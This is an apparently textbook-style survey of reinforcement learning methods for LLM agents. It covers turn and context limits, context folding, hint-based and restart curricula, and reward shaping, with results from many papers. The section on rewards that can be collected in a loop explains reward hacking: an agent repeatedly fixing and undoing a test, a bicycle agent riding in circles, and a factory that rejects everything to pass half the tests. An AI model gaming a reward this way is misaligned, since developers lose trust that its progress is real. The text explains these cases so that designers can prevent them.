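Long rollouts use a lot of compute, so developers cap them. A turn limit ends a rollout after a fixed number of actions. A rollout also ends when the record of commands and output no longer fits in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. An agent that reaches either limit before finishing usually receives a reward of 0, even if it was two turns away from a correct repair.

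### How a tight limit favours short strategies

Suppose an agent working on the leap-day bug writes a quick patch in 90% of its rollouts. This takes 10 turns and succeeds 20% of the time. In the other 10%, it reproduces the crash, traces the date through the code and runs the full tests. This investigation takes 30 turns and succeeds 60% of the time.

| | Limit of 20 turns | Limit of 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
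| Average reward, quick patch | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average reward, investigation | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average reward, all rollouts | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Investigation compared with the average | −0.18 | +0.36 |

For the same agent and task, training makes the investigation less likely under the 20-turn limit and more likely under the 40-turn limit. Raising the limit later may not bring the investigation back. If it has fallen from 10% to 0.1% of rollouts by then, the chance that a group of 32 rollouts contains at least one has dropped from 97% to 3%.

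*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) recorded how many turns successful rollouts took partway through training. On AppWorld, the median was 14 turns, but one success in ten took more than 37. A limit of 15 would have cut off nearly half of these successes. Qwen2.5-7B trained with a fixed limit of 15 turns solved 21.5% of AppWorld tasks on average, compared with 31.1% when trained with a limit of 50. On BFCL, where the median success took 11 turns, the shorter limit did better (66.9% against 60.4%), and training with the longer one was unstable.

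They also tried fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns. Performance rose until the limit reached about 30 turns on AppWorld and 20 on BFCL, then stayed roughly level.

### Raising the limit in stages

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, proposed ScalingInter-RL, a method that starts with a short turn limit and raises it during training so that the agent first masters what it can finish quickly. For questions that the agent answers by querying a search engine, they raised the limit every 100 training steps, from 5 turns to 8 and then to 10.

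With a fixed limit of 5 turns, the reward on these questions rose steadily and then levelled off. With 10 turns from the start, the agent earned more at first, but its reward soon collapsed as it began repeating unnecessary actions. The staged run eventually earned more than either of these. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, the difficulty of telling which of many actions earned the reward, and the reinforcement of useless habits that happened to accompany a success.

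They compared staging with ordinary reinforcement learning in five environments, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Environment | Before training | Ordinary training | Staged limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Science laboratory (SciWorld) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

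Staging scored higher in every comparison, but some of the differences are tiny. Going by the percentages, it solved two more tasks out of 50 in WebArena and two more out of 100 in TextCraft. Xi and colleagues highlight its success on the deepest crafting tasks, where ordinary training scored zero, but there were only three of these and the staged model solved one. The gains on the search questions (17 more out of 400) and SciWorld (13 more out of 200) are better evidence.

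A revised version of *AgentGym-RL* tests seven variations of the schedule on the search questions. All scored between 36.8% and 39.1%, so the exact stages hardly matter. One variation began at 8 turns and still reached 37.6%. If a 10-turn limit caused the earlier collapse, a safe starting limit and a harmful one are close together.

Training does not always collapse when the turn limit is long from the start. Pu and colleagues allowed 50 turns from the first step of their CANOPY run, and performance improved until the end. They used groups of 32 and a KL penalty, either of which may have kept training stable.

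Staging doesn't always save computation either. Xi and colleagues report large savings. *Long-MDR* (2026), which raises a research agent's limit to 75 tool calls, notes that early in training the later turns of a long rollout use a lot of compute and contribute little to the reward, so one might expect staging to save compute. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit steadily from 10 to 50 turns on AppWorld, the model needed 74 million tokens to reach a success rate that it reached with 50 million under a fixed 50-turn limit. Their schedule allowed fewer than 30 turns for the first 100 steps, which is too few for many AppWorld tasks.

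Their own method sets the limit from the agent's successes instead of a fixed schedule. The target is the 90th percentile of the lengths of the last 100 successful rollouts, plus 10 turns. After each training step, the limit moves a tenth of the way up or down towards this target. This method reached the same success rate with 36 million tokens. Across three runs, its average final success rate was 39.5%, compared with 36.2% for the steady increase, a difference within the variation between runs. Its peak performance was only 0.4 points above that of the fixed 50-turn limit, so its main benefit was using fewer tokens.

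### When the context window fills up first

An agent can run out of context long before it runs out of turns. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two context window sizes for Seed-OSS-36B on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions in which each search or web page can add thousands of tokens. With a window of 32,768 tokens, the untrained model made 3.8 tool calls per question and answered 28.6% correctly. With 327,680 tokens, it made 10.8 calls and answered 47.8% correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger window raised the number of calls from 26 to 50 and the success rate from 43.6% to 55.2%.

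A larger window takes more compute, and models often use information less well when it is buried in a long text. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares a search agent trained with its full history to one trained with a limit on how much old tool output stays in its context. The limited agent performed better and made more tool calls in testing, an average of 54.9 compared with 29.5, with less than half as much text in its context. Discarding text can therefore help, provided the agent keeps what it will need.

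### Folding away finished subtasks

Sun and colleagues trained an agent to decide for itself when to discard text, using two additional actions called branch and return. In the leap-day repair, it might work like this:

1. The agent opens a branch and writes instructions for a subtask, such as finding every function that adds a year to a date.
2. It works on the subtask with the earlier conversation still in view. It may run 15 commands and read 12,000 tokens of code, but it can't open another branch inside this one.
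3. It returns a short message, for example that two functions add a year and neither handles 29 February.
4. The system removes the branch's commands and output from the context. The agent continues its main work with only the message.

The context window was 32,768 tokens and the agent could open up to ten branches, so a rollout could total 327,680 tokens while the model attended to at most a tenth of them at once.

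The training method, FoldGRPO, gives each token the agent writes the advantage

(clip(R + Q) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where R is the outcome reward, Q is a penalty on that token, and clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Q is −1 for text in the main thread once that thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch. It is −0.2 for all the text in a branch that strayed from its subtask, as judged by a small language model, and −1 for a failed tool call.

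If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, an ordinary token in a successful rollout has an advantage of +1.73. The advantage drops to +1.27 in a branch that strayed and to −0.58 in an overfull main thread, the same as in a failed rollout. The penalties have no effect on failed rollouts, because clipping brings the sum of reward and penalty back to 0. If all eight rollouts fail, the agent therefore learns nothing about either folding or the task.

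The outcome reward indirectly measures whether a return message contains the right facts, and none of the penalties do. If the message mentions only one of two faulty functions, the agent repairs only that one, the tests fail, and training makes the message less likely along with everything else in that rollout. If another rollout's message mentions both and the repair succeeds, training makes that message more likely.

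The table shows the success rate of Seed-OSS-36B before and after reinforcement learning:

| How the agent handles its history | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, 32,768 tokens | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| Keeps everything, 327,680 tokens | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summarises when the small window is full | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folds, trained on the outcome alone | 42.0% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 56.4% |
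| Folds, trained with the penalties | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

Before training, folding performed worse than a large context window. After training, it performed better on the research questions, and the agent's tool calls rose from 13 to 19 per question. On software repair, folding led by only three tasks out of 500, so its main benefit there was matching the large window's results with a tenth of the active context. The benefit of the penalties is also uncertain, since it amounts to eight more correct answers on the 150 research questions and eight more successful repairs out of 500.

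### Learning to summarise and to look things up

*CompactionRL* (2026) trains an agent to summarise its history when the window is nearly full:

1. After each turn, the system checks how much of the window is left.
2. If the remaining space falls below a threshold, the model writes a summary of the work so far.
3. The system replaces the history with the summary and the last two turns, which it keeps word for word so that the agent still knows the exact current state.
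4. The agent continues, and can repeat the process each time the window fills.

The method trains the model on writing summaries and carrying out the task together, so the result of the repair also affects what the model learns to keep in its summaries. Unlike folding, summarization can interrupt the agent partway through a line of reasoning, because the amount of text triggers it.

Each summary can also lose information the task still requires. If each one preserves everything required with probability 0.95, a rollout with ten summaries keeps it all 60% of the time. With probability 0.8, that falls to 11%. It is hard to tell from the outcome reward which summary failed, since the consequence may appear fifty turns later. *RECAP* (2026) therefore trains summaries with a more direct signal than task success. Its agents made fewer tool calls and used fewer tokens on research questions and software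 repair.

Another solution is to let the agent recover what was removed from its context. *Memex(RL)* (2026) stores the full records outside the context and leaves the agent a short index of them. The agent can then fetch details such as the exact text of an error message when it needs them. It has to learn what to label and when to look, but information missing from a poor summary is no longer lost.

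### Allowing more turns after training

A developer can train with a moderate limit and raise it when the agent is in use. Pu and colleagues trained with 50 turns and 32,000 tokens, then tested the same model with 100 turns and 61,000 tokens:

| AppWorld test set | Base model, larger limits | Trained model, training limits | Trained model, larger limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Normal | 32.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% |
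| Test-Challenge | 19.7% | 54.6% | 66.1% |

Test-Challenge includes apps that never appear in training. Pu and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from these apps and from the hardest tasks, as one would expect if the agent had been reaching its limits. The base model gained even more on Test-Normal, from 22.8% to 32.4%, but remained far behind the trained model. On SWE-bench Verified, larger limits raised the trained model's score from 47.9% to 50.2%.

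In the AppWorld comparison, the tests with larger limits also used a lower sampling temperature (0.6 instead of 0.9) and excluded unlikely tokens. These sampling changes often improve average success by themselves, so it is unclear how much of the 11.5-point rise on Test-Challenge came from the additional turns.

### Training with many limits at once

An agent trained with one generous turn limit can do badly when it has fewer turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a simple remedy called BudgetMix. For each group of 16 rollouts, BudgetMix picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. The prompt tells the model how many turns it has in total and how many remain. A rollout that runs out of turns earns a reward of 0.

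The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-8B, first with a quarter of the full limit and then with all of it:

| Task (full limit) | Base model | GRPO, full limit only | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid puzzle (70 turns) | 34.0% / 58.5% | 31.9% / 78.0% | 40.8% / 79.6% |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 42.8% / 56.8% | 31.5% / 66.5% | 45.5% / 66.8% |
| BFCL, tool use (24) | 4.8% / 37.8% | 3.8% / 45.0% | 10.5% / 47.2% |
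| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 29.8% / 40.8% | 27.0% / 49.4% | 33.1% / 50.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, the model did worse after ordinary training than before it on all four tasks. The programming result is the most telling because the agent submits a complete program every turn, so it could in principle solve any problem on the first. The model had apparently learned to rely on later corrections at the expense of its early attempts.

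Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the full turn limit and by 1.3 points with the full limit. Its rollouts have an average limit of about 55% of the full one.

Short limits suppress slow strategies in the leap-day example, but the turn count in the prompt probably prevents this in BudgetMix, because the model can learn to investigate when it has 40 turns and to patch quickly when it has 20. Zhu and colleagues did not test BudgetMix without the turn count, so this explanation is a guess.

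### Choosing a limit from pilot runs

The pilot that measures the base model's success rate can also supply the turn limit, as long as its own limit is generous. A pilot capped at 20 turns would miss successes that take 30. The developer should record the number of turns and tokens in each successful rollout separately for each level of difficulty, because easy tasks will otherwise dominate the data. Pu and colleagues chose limits that covered the pilot's successes on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues' rule, the 90th percentile plus 10 turns, would give limits of 47 turns for AppWorld and 34 for BFCL when applied to the lengths they measured. Both are in the range where raising the limit further brought no improvement.

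Without the added turns, the limit cannot rise during training, because no success can be longer than the current limit and so the target can never exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the added turns, the limit shrank to about 7 turns and success on AppWorld fell to 15%. The right number to add is uncertain. Success was 12% with 5 additional turns, 39% with 10, 26% with 15 and 33% with 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven pattern to variation between runs, but the standard deviation across repeated runs of their method was only 2.4 points, too small to explain it.

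The controller waits for 20 successes before changing the turn limit, because a percentile computed from fewer is unreliable. If the pilot produces only a few successes, the length of a known solution gives a lower bound for the limit, and the agent will need additional turns to look around and correct mistakes.

A limit is probably too low if many successful rollouts end just below it, or if many failed ones stop while the agent is still making progress. The most direct check is to run one checkpoint on the same held-out tasks with the current limit and with twice as many turns, keeping the sampling settings the same. A clear rise in success means the training limit is cutting off rollouts that would have succeeded. If success stays the same and the agent repeats commands in the last turns of failed rollouts, the limit is higher than the agent can currently use.

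Turn and token limits need separate checks. In the CANOPY run, the token limit cut off only 0.18% of rollouts, but the turn limit may have ended many. Rollouts averaged 42.5 turns out of a possible 50, so at least half of them must have used 35 or more. If an agent folds or summarises its context, repeated searches suggest that its summaries are losing facts it still needs.

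## Starting the agent closer to success

Higher limits don't help if the agent would still fail in every rollout it is practical to run. A developer can instead start the agent at a point from which it sometimes succeeds, train it there, and remove this help as the agent improves.

The idea of starting an agent closer to success is older than language-model agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting keys and avoiding traps, random actions earn a first reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one play-through that scored 71,500 points and started their agent just before the end of that play-through. They moved the start further back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point. Eventually the agent played the whole game and scored 74,500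 points.

On a twenty-step combination lock, the same procedure begins with 19 correct choices already made. The player needs two attempts on average to find the last one, two more to find the one before it, and so on. If the player remembers each correct choice after one success, opening the lock takes about 40 attempts instead of a million. Salimans and Chen confirmed the pattern on a similar toy problem, where training time grew with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. The method was much less effective on the other Atari games they tried, Gravitar and Pitfall. It also requires a game that can restart from any point in the demonstration.

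### Continuing from part of a known solution

In mathematics, the state of an attempt is just the text so far, so a developer can recreate any point in a solution by putting its opening into the prompt. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used this to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. The name stands for privileged on-policy exploration, because the model sees part of a solution that it won't have when someone uses it later. The method works as follows:

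1. Cut a human-written solution at evenly spaced points and let the base model continue from each.
2. Keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and original problems. The reward depends on the final answer, and the update covers only the text that the model wrote.

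A short opening can greatly increase signal coverage. If it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, coverage for a group of eight rises from 0.8% to 83%. An opening that contains most of the solution would make every attempt succeed, which again leaves no gradient.

The table shows how the model did on the hard training problems after training, without any guidance in the prompt. Before training, it solved 0.6% of them on average, and its pass@16 was 7.4%.

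| Training problems | Average success, unguided → guided training | pass@16, unguided → guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone achieved most of the gain in average success. This is not very surprising, because 128 failures rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, and the model could evidently solve some of these problems occasionally. Guidance had a larger effect on pass@16, and it helped most when the training mixture also contained easy problems.

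The benefit for new problems was smaller. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, guidance left average success on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, almost unchanged at 62%. On the harder HMMT contest, it raised average success from 37.0% to 40.5% and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

### How easy problems can hold back hard ones

In the unguided runs, adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard set. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy training to keep improving where it already earns reward at the expense of everything else. Most groups with mixed results come from easy problems, so these problems largely determine how the shared weights change. Cheng and colleagues found a related effect, in which an update for one problem can damage performance on another.

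Dilution may explain part of the loss, because only a fifth of the problems in the largest unguided mixture were hard. But dilution alone would only slow progress, and with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, pass@32 on the hard ones rose quickly at first and then levelled off below the result of training on hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem delayed progress on the hard one much more than an equally easy but closely related problem did.

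Qu and colleagues also tried to encourage exploration without using solutions. A bonus for varied choices and a looser limit on the size of updates both made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training. All three methods depend on the model finding a first success by itself.

### Why the skill carries over

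The model never trains on the guidance text, so it isn't obvious why guided training should improve its unguided attempts. Qu and colleagues suggest that guided training teaches the model to finish from certain intermediate states. In an unguided attempt, the model then only needs to reach a similar state, and training can reinforce the steps that led there.

Reasoning models make this easier because they often go back and check earlier steps. When a guided attempt re-derives part of the opening, it passes through states close to the original problem, so a success also rewards the model's behaviour in those states.

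To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the opening. Success on guided problems rose, but pass@32 on unguided problems fell. This supports their explanation, although the instruction may also have changed how the model reasons in other ways.

### Other sources of help

A developer without human solutions may have successful attempts left over from earlier training runs. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused such attempts in a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They took three openings from each solution, each between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on these together with the original problems.

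PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the best alternative with half the computation, including the initial sampling. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 points higher. Openings written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as openings Llama wrote itself. Using another model's openings is helpful because a model's own successes are hardest to collect on the problems where the developer most needs them.

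Setlur and colleagues also trained on guided problems alone and still saw improvement on the original problems. When all the openings were very long, the improvement took more training but was measurable by step 800.

The model can also write its own hints if it has a reference solution to summarise. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SAGE, in which the model first attempts a problem several times unaided. If every attempt fails, it reads the reference solution and writes a short plan, then tries again with the plan in its prompt. The hints have three levels, each more informative than the last, and the model moves up a level only if every attempt fails again.

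SAGE modestly improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints. Llama-3.2-3B scored 23.9%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary GRPO, and two stronger Qwen models gained 1.2 and 1.3 points over GRPO. For Llama, the share of training problems that never produced a success fell from 40% to 30%. Liao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps, but SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on one of the Qwen models. A faster version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long. It kept more than half of the gain for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but very little of it for Qwen3-4B.

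A stronger model does not necessarily write more useful hints. A competing method with hints from GPT-5.2 scored slightly below plain GRPO on all three models. That method also mixes hinted and unhinted attempts in one group, so the hints may not be the cause of the lower scores. In a cleaner comparison within SAGE, training with hints rewritten by the current model scored 2.9 points higher than training with a fixed set written beforehand. A hint is most useful when it brings the success rate close to one half, and the hint that does this changes as the model improves.

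In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger teacher only on problems near the model's capability boundary, the line between problems it can solve within a given number of attempts and those it can't. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem and recorded when the first correct one appeared. In each round, the teacher wrote solutions to ten problems that the model had solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve within 256. The model trained on these 20 solutions by imitation, then on a wider set of problems by reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 across five models was on average 9.8 points higher than before training, compared with 0.5 points lower after ordinary reinforcement learning.

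In 538 cases, a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that a base model had solved. Chance probably accounts for some of the changes in both directions. A problem with a success rate of one in 300 has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, so a second set of attempts by the base model would also have solved some of the 538.

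The results also varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@256 on two of the three test sets. The comparison changes both the teacher's solutions and the choice of training problems at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Agents that act in an environment

An agent's starting point includes both its prompt and its environment. If the prompt describes a test file for the leap-day bug but the file isn't in the repository, the agent's next command will fail. The developer therefore has to put the environment in the state the prompt describes, either by restoring a saved copy or by resetting the environment and replaying the actions. *SERO* (2026) saves copies, storing a simulator snapshot at every state the agent visits.

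Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, used replay to train Qwen3-1.7B from up to three intermediate points in each rollout by a stronger teacher. They discarded any replay in which the environment's responses did not match the original. The table gives the average success rate, followed by pass@8:

| Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the normal start | 64.9% / 82.8% | 93.5% / 96.7% | 63.6% / 87.3% |
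| GRPO with replayed openings | 66.3% / 78.8% | 92.9% / 97.8% | 52.6% / 80.0% |
| The same, also training on the teacher's opening actions | 81.6% / 96.0% | 94.3% / 100% | 70.3% / 94.5% |
| Imitating whole teacher rollouts, then GRPO | 86.6% / 93.9% | 94.9% / 97.8% | 74.3% / 90.5% |

Replay alone, the closest equivalent of POPE, helped little and lowered success in ALFWorld by 11 points. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that the mathematics results may not transfer. A possible reason, based on Qu and colleagues' explanation, is that an agent that starts with the crash already reproduced has little cause to reproduce it again, so it may never practise the opening moves in guided rollouts. Training on the teacher's opening actions makes up for this, as does an ordinary supervised warm start, which gave the highest average success in all three environments.

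Moving the start back gradually also makes the agent practise the earlier moves. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent near the end of a successful rollout and moves the start back a few actions each time the agent becomes reliable. From each starting point, the agent tries several short openings, then several continuations from where each one ends. An opening's credit depends on how often its continuations succeed, so it can receive a useful signal long before the agent can complete the whole task. Suppose three of four continuations succeed after the agent reproduces the crash, and one of four after it edits an unrelated file. If the agent tries both openings equally often, the average success rate is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25.

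Staying on the known solution leaves the agent unprepared for its own mistakes. Du and colleagues therefore add a second stage in which the agent starts from the beginning and practises from whatever states its own actions lead to. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 90.1% of tasks in ALFWorld and 80.2% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. An earlier method that only moves the start back along known solutions reached 83.0% and 61.0%, and GRPO reached 72.8% and 56.8%. Du and colleagues took the baseline figures from other papers, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap.

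These methods all require an environment that the developer can restore. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) also lets the agent rewind to an earlier state while keeping what it learned from the abandoned attempt. Live services usually can't be restored or rewound, so the developer has to build a simulated copy or start the agent at the normal point and give it written help.

Written help for agents needs to be chosen carefully. *PACT* (2026) gives each training task an expert's record of tool use but removes the final answer. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) studies a method in which a second copy of the model receives extra information and re-scores the agent's actions. Applying the single-turn version directly to agents can make them worse. The paper proposes giving the second copy a short diagnosis of what went wrong at each turn instead of the later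 actions, which the agent could not have seen when it chose. A developer can also use a reference solution to score partial progress without changing where the agent starts.

### Learning from help or copying it

Guided training seems to do more than teach a model to imitate the solutions it sees, because training directly on those solutions worked far worse for Qu and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the human solutions gave an average success rate of 2.0% on the hard problems, compared with 15.5% for POPE. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the shorter openings did not close the gap.

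Setlur and colleagues examined this more directly by tracking which theorems a model mentioned while it trained on openings from a single solution. At first, nearly 90% of its guided answers used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the openings. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using a theorem of Dirichlet rose from under 2%. The model's unguided answers changed in the same way. Keyword counts on one problem are weak evidence, but they show that a model can switch from the strategy in its guidance to one that earns more reward.

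These methods still rely partly on imitation. After POPE training, the model often reused ideas from the guidance when answering without it, and Wang and colleagues' agents improved mainly when trained on the teacher's actions. Borrowing ideas is not a problem for most developers, as long as the agent can use them without help and on other tasks.

### Detecting dependence on hints

The basic check is to measure success with and without hints at every checkpoint. If success rises with hints but stays flat or falls without them, this suggests the model depends on the hints. Qu and colleagues produced this pattern when they told the model not to revisit the guidance. Training reward alone can't reveal the problem if it combines both kinds of attempt. In SAGE, the model receives a hint only after failing without one, so how often it needs hints is also informative. For Llama-3.2-3B, hint use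 fell during training.

Leaving some prompts without help from the start reduces the risk. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, added solved examples of similar problems to a share of the prompts and lowered that share to zero by the end of training. On a set of number-pattern puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% when half the prompts had examples at the start of training, 26% when none did, and 23% when all did. The gains on other tasks were sometimes much larger, such as from 5.0% to 26.3% on problems in the unfamiliar programming language Q, and they lasted after the examples were removed. But with a different training algorithm, the examples lowered success on two of five puzzle types. Agashe and colleagues leave longer agent tasks to future work.

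An agent can also do well without hints because it has memorised a route. The Montezuma's Revenge agent did learn to wait for a key to reappear, which Salimans and Chen had not known was possible. But when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000. A developer can test a software agent similarly by renaming files, moving the bug to another module or reordering the test output. The test set should also include tasks for which the agent never received a hint, and the results should be compared with those of an unguided run that used the same total computation, including the computation used to find the solutions and write the hints.

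## Rewarding partial progress without rewarding the wrong thing

Intermediate rewards let an agent learn from failed attempts by changing how the developer scores them, rather than where they begin, as hints and restarts do. Suppose the leap-day repair has 40 tests, two of which the bug broke, and all eight attempts in a group fail. An outcome reward gives each attempt 0. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, a patch that makes one of the broken tests pass earns 0.975 and a patch that changes nothing earns 0.95. This difference gives the group a gradient.

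The same reward can also favor the wrong behavior. An agent that starts a proper rewrite of the date module and breaks four working tests on the way gets 0.85, less than it would get for an empty patch, though its code may be much closer to a full repair. GRPO exaggerates the difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven attempts submit empty patches and the eighth submits the unfinished rewrite, the rewrite gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the other seven had solved the task.

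### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

Suppose two tests are failing, and the agent earns 0.1 each time one starts to pass and 1 for the complete repair. It can fix one test, undo the fix and fix it again, which earns 0.1 every two turns. Over 50 turns that adds up to 2.5, while an agent that repairs both tests and stops earns 1.2. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal received rewards for progress and learned to ride in a loop.

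Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is. For each move from s to a new state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discount). In the example, let Φ be 0.1 for each repaired test and γ be 1. Fixing a test then earns 0.1, undoing the fix costs 0.1, and the loop earns nothing.

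Over a whole attempt of T moves, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving a discounted total of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the developer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's score then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change apart from rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

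This guarantee makes potential-based shaping almost useless for ordinary GRPO. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. A group of eight failures still gives no gradient. Shaping can help a learner that assigns credit turn by turn, such as PPO with a critic. However, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the benefit depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the rewards the task already gives.

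A developer who wants to tell failed attempts apart by their total score therefore has to give up part of the guarantee, for example by using the imperfect reward only temporarily.

### Partial credit first, then all or nothing

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks where an outcome reward gave no signal. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Some parts remove a colour from the front of the tape, and others add one to the end. The researchers wrote new puzzles in a text language they invented for describing factories, so the base model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

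Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If the attempts are independent, 12,800 straight failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, making 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles per step, with no KL penalty. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the factory passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
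| Fraction of tests passed | Rose at first, then levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts passed every test |
| Fraction of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Full success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then jumped to nearly 100% |

After the third run, the model solved every test puzzle.

The order of the two rewards matters because each fails at a different stage. Early on, no attempt passes every test, so only the partial reward can move the model towards factories that nearly work. Later, the partial reward gives too much credit to factories that will never work. If half the tapes in a puzzle's tests should be rejected, a factory that rejects everything passes half the tests. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for this, but the model can learn from it only if an attempt occasionally succeeds. Even at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, with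 768 attempts per step, a success would appear only about once every 13 steps, and the group containing it would supply that step's whole update. If the all-or-nothing reward had come first, the model would have had nothing to learn from in that phase, so the run would have amounted to training on partial credit alone, which stalled.

The 450 flat steps took about 346,000 attempts, or about 32 hours at the speed the researchers report for their 16 H100 GPUs. A developer watching the average success rate might well have stopped the run. Counting individual successes would have been more informative, because one success in several thousand attempts is enough to learn from but barely changes the average.

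Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the wait before the jump. When they included up to three recent successful solutions in a puzzle's next group of attempts, the jump came earlier but the model then converged more slowly, probably because an older policy had written those solutions. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also led to an earlier jump but made training less stable.

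The same long plateau and sudden jump appeared when a different model, Nemotron-14B, was trained on the same puzzles. A warm-up also helped on an easier family of puzzles that the base model occasionally solved. After 100 steps of training with partial credit, all-or-nothing training improved faster and more steadily than it did without the warm-up.

But partial credit didn't work on a harder family, called PREPEND. The fraction of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and no attempt passed them all. So a rising partial reward is poor evidence that complete successes will follow.

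### Rewarding steps towards a known solution

Test results describe only the finished product. If a developer has a reference solution, it can also serve to score the steps along the way. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, do this without showing the model any of the solution:

1. A language model divides the reference solution into points, such as the intermediate results of a proof. The last point is the goal. The same model records which points depend on which.
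2. The model in training attempts the problem unaided.
3. The system cuts the attempt into segments, either at turn boundaries or into four chunks of equal length.
4. A judge, also a language model, reads the attempt up to the end of each segment and counts the reference points it has reached.
5. Each segment earns the increase in that count.

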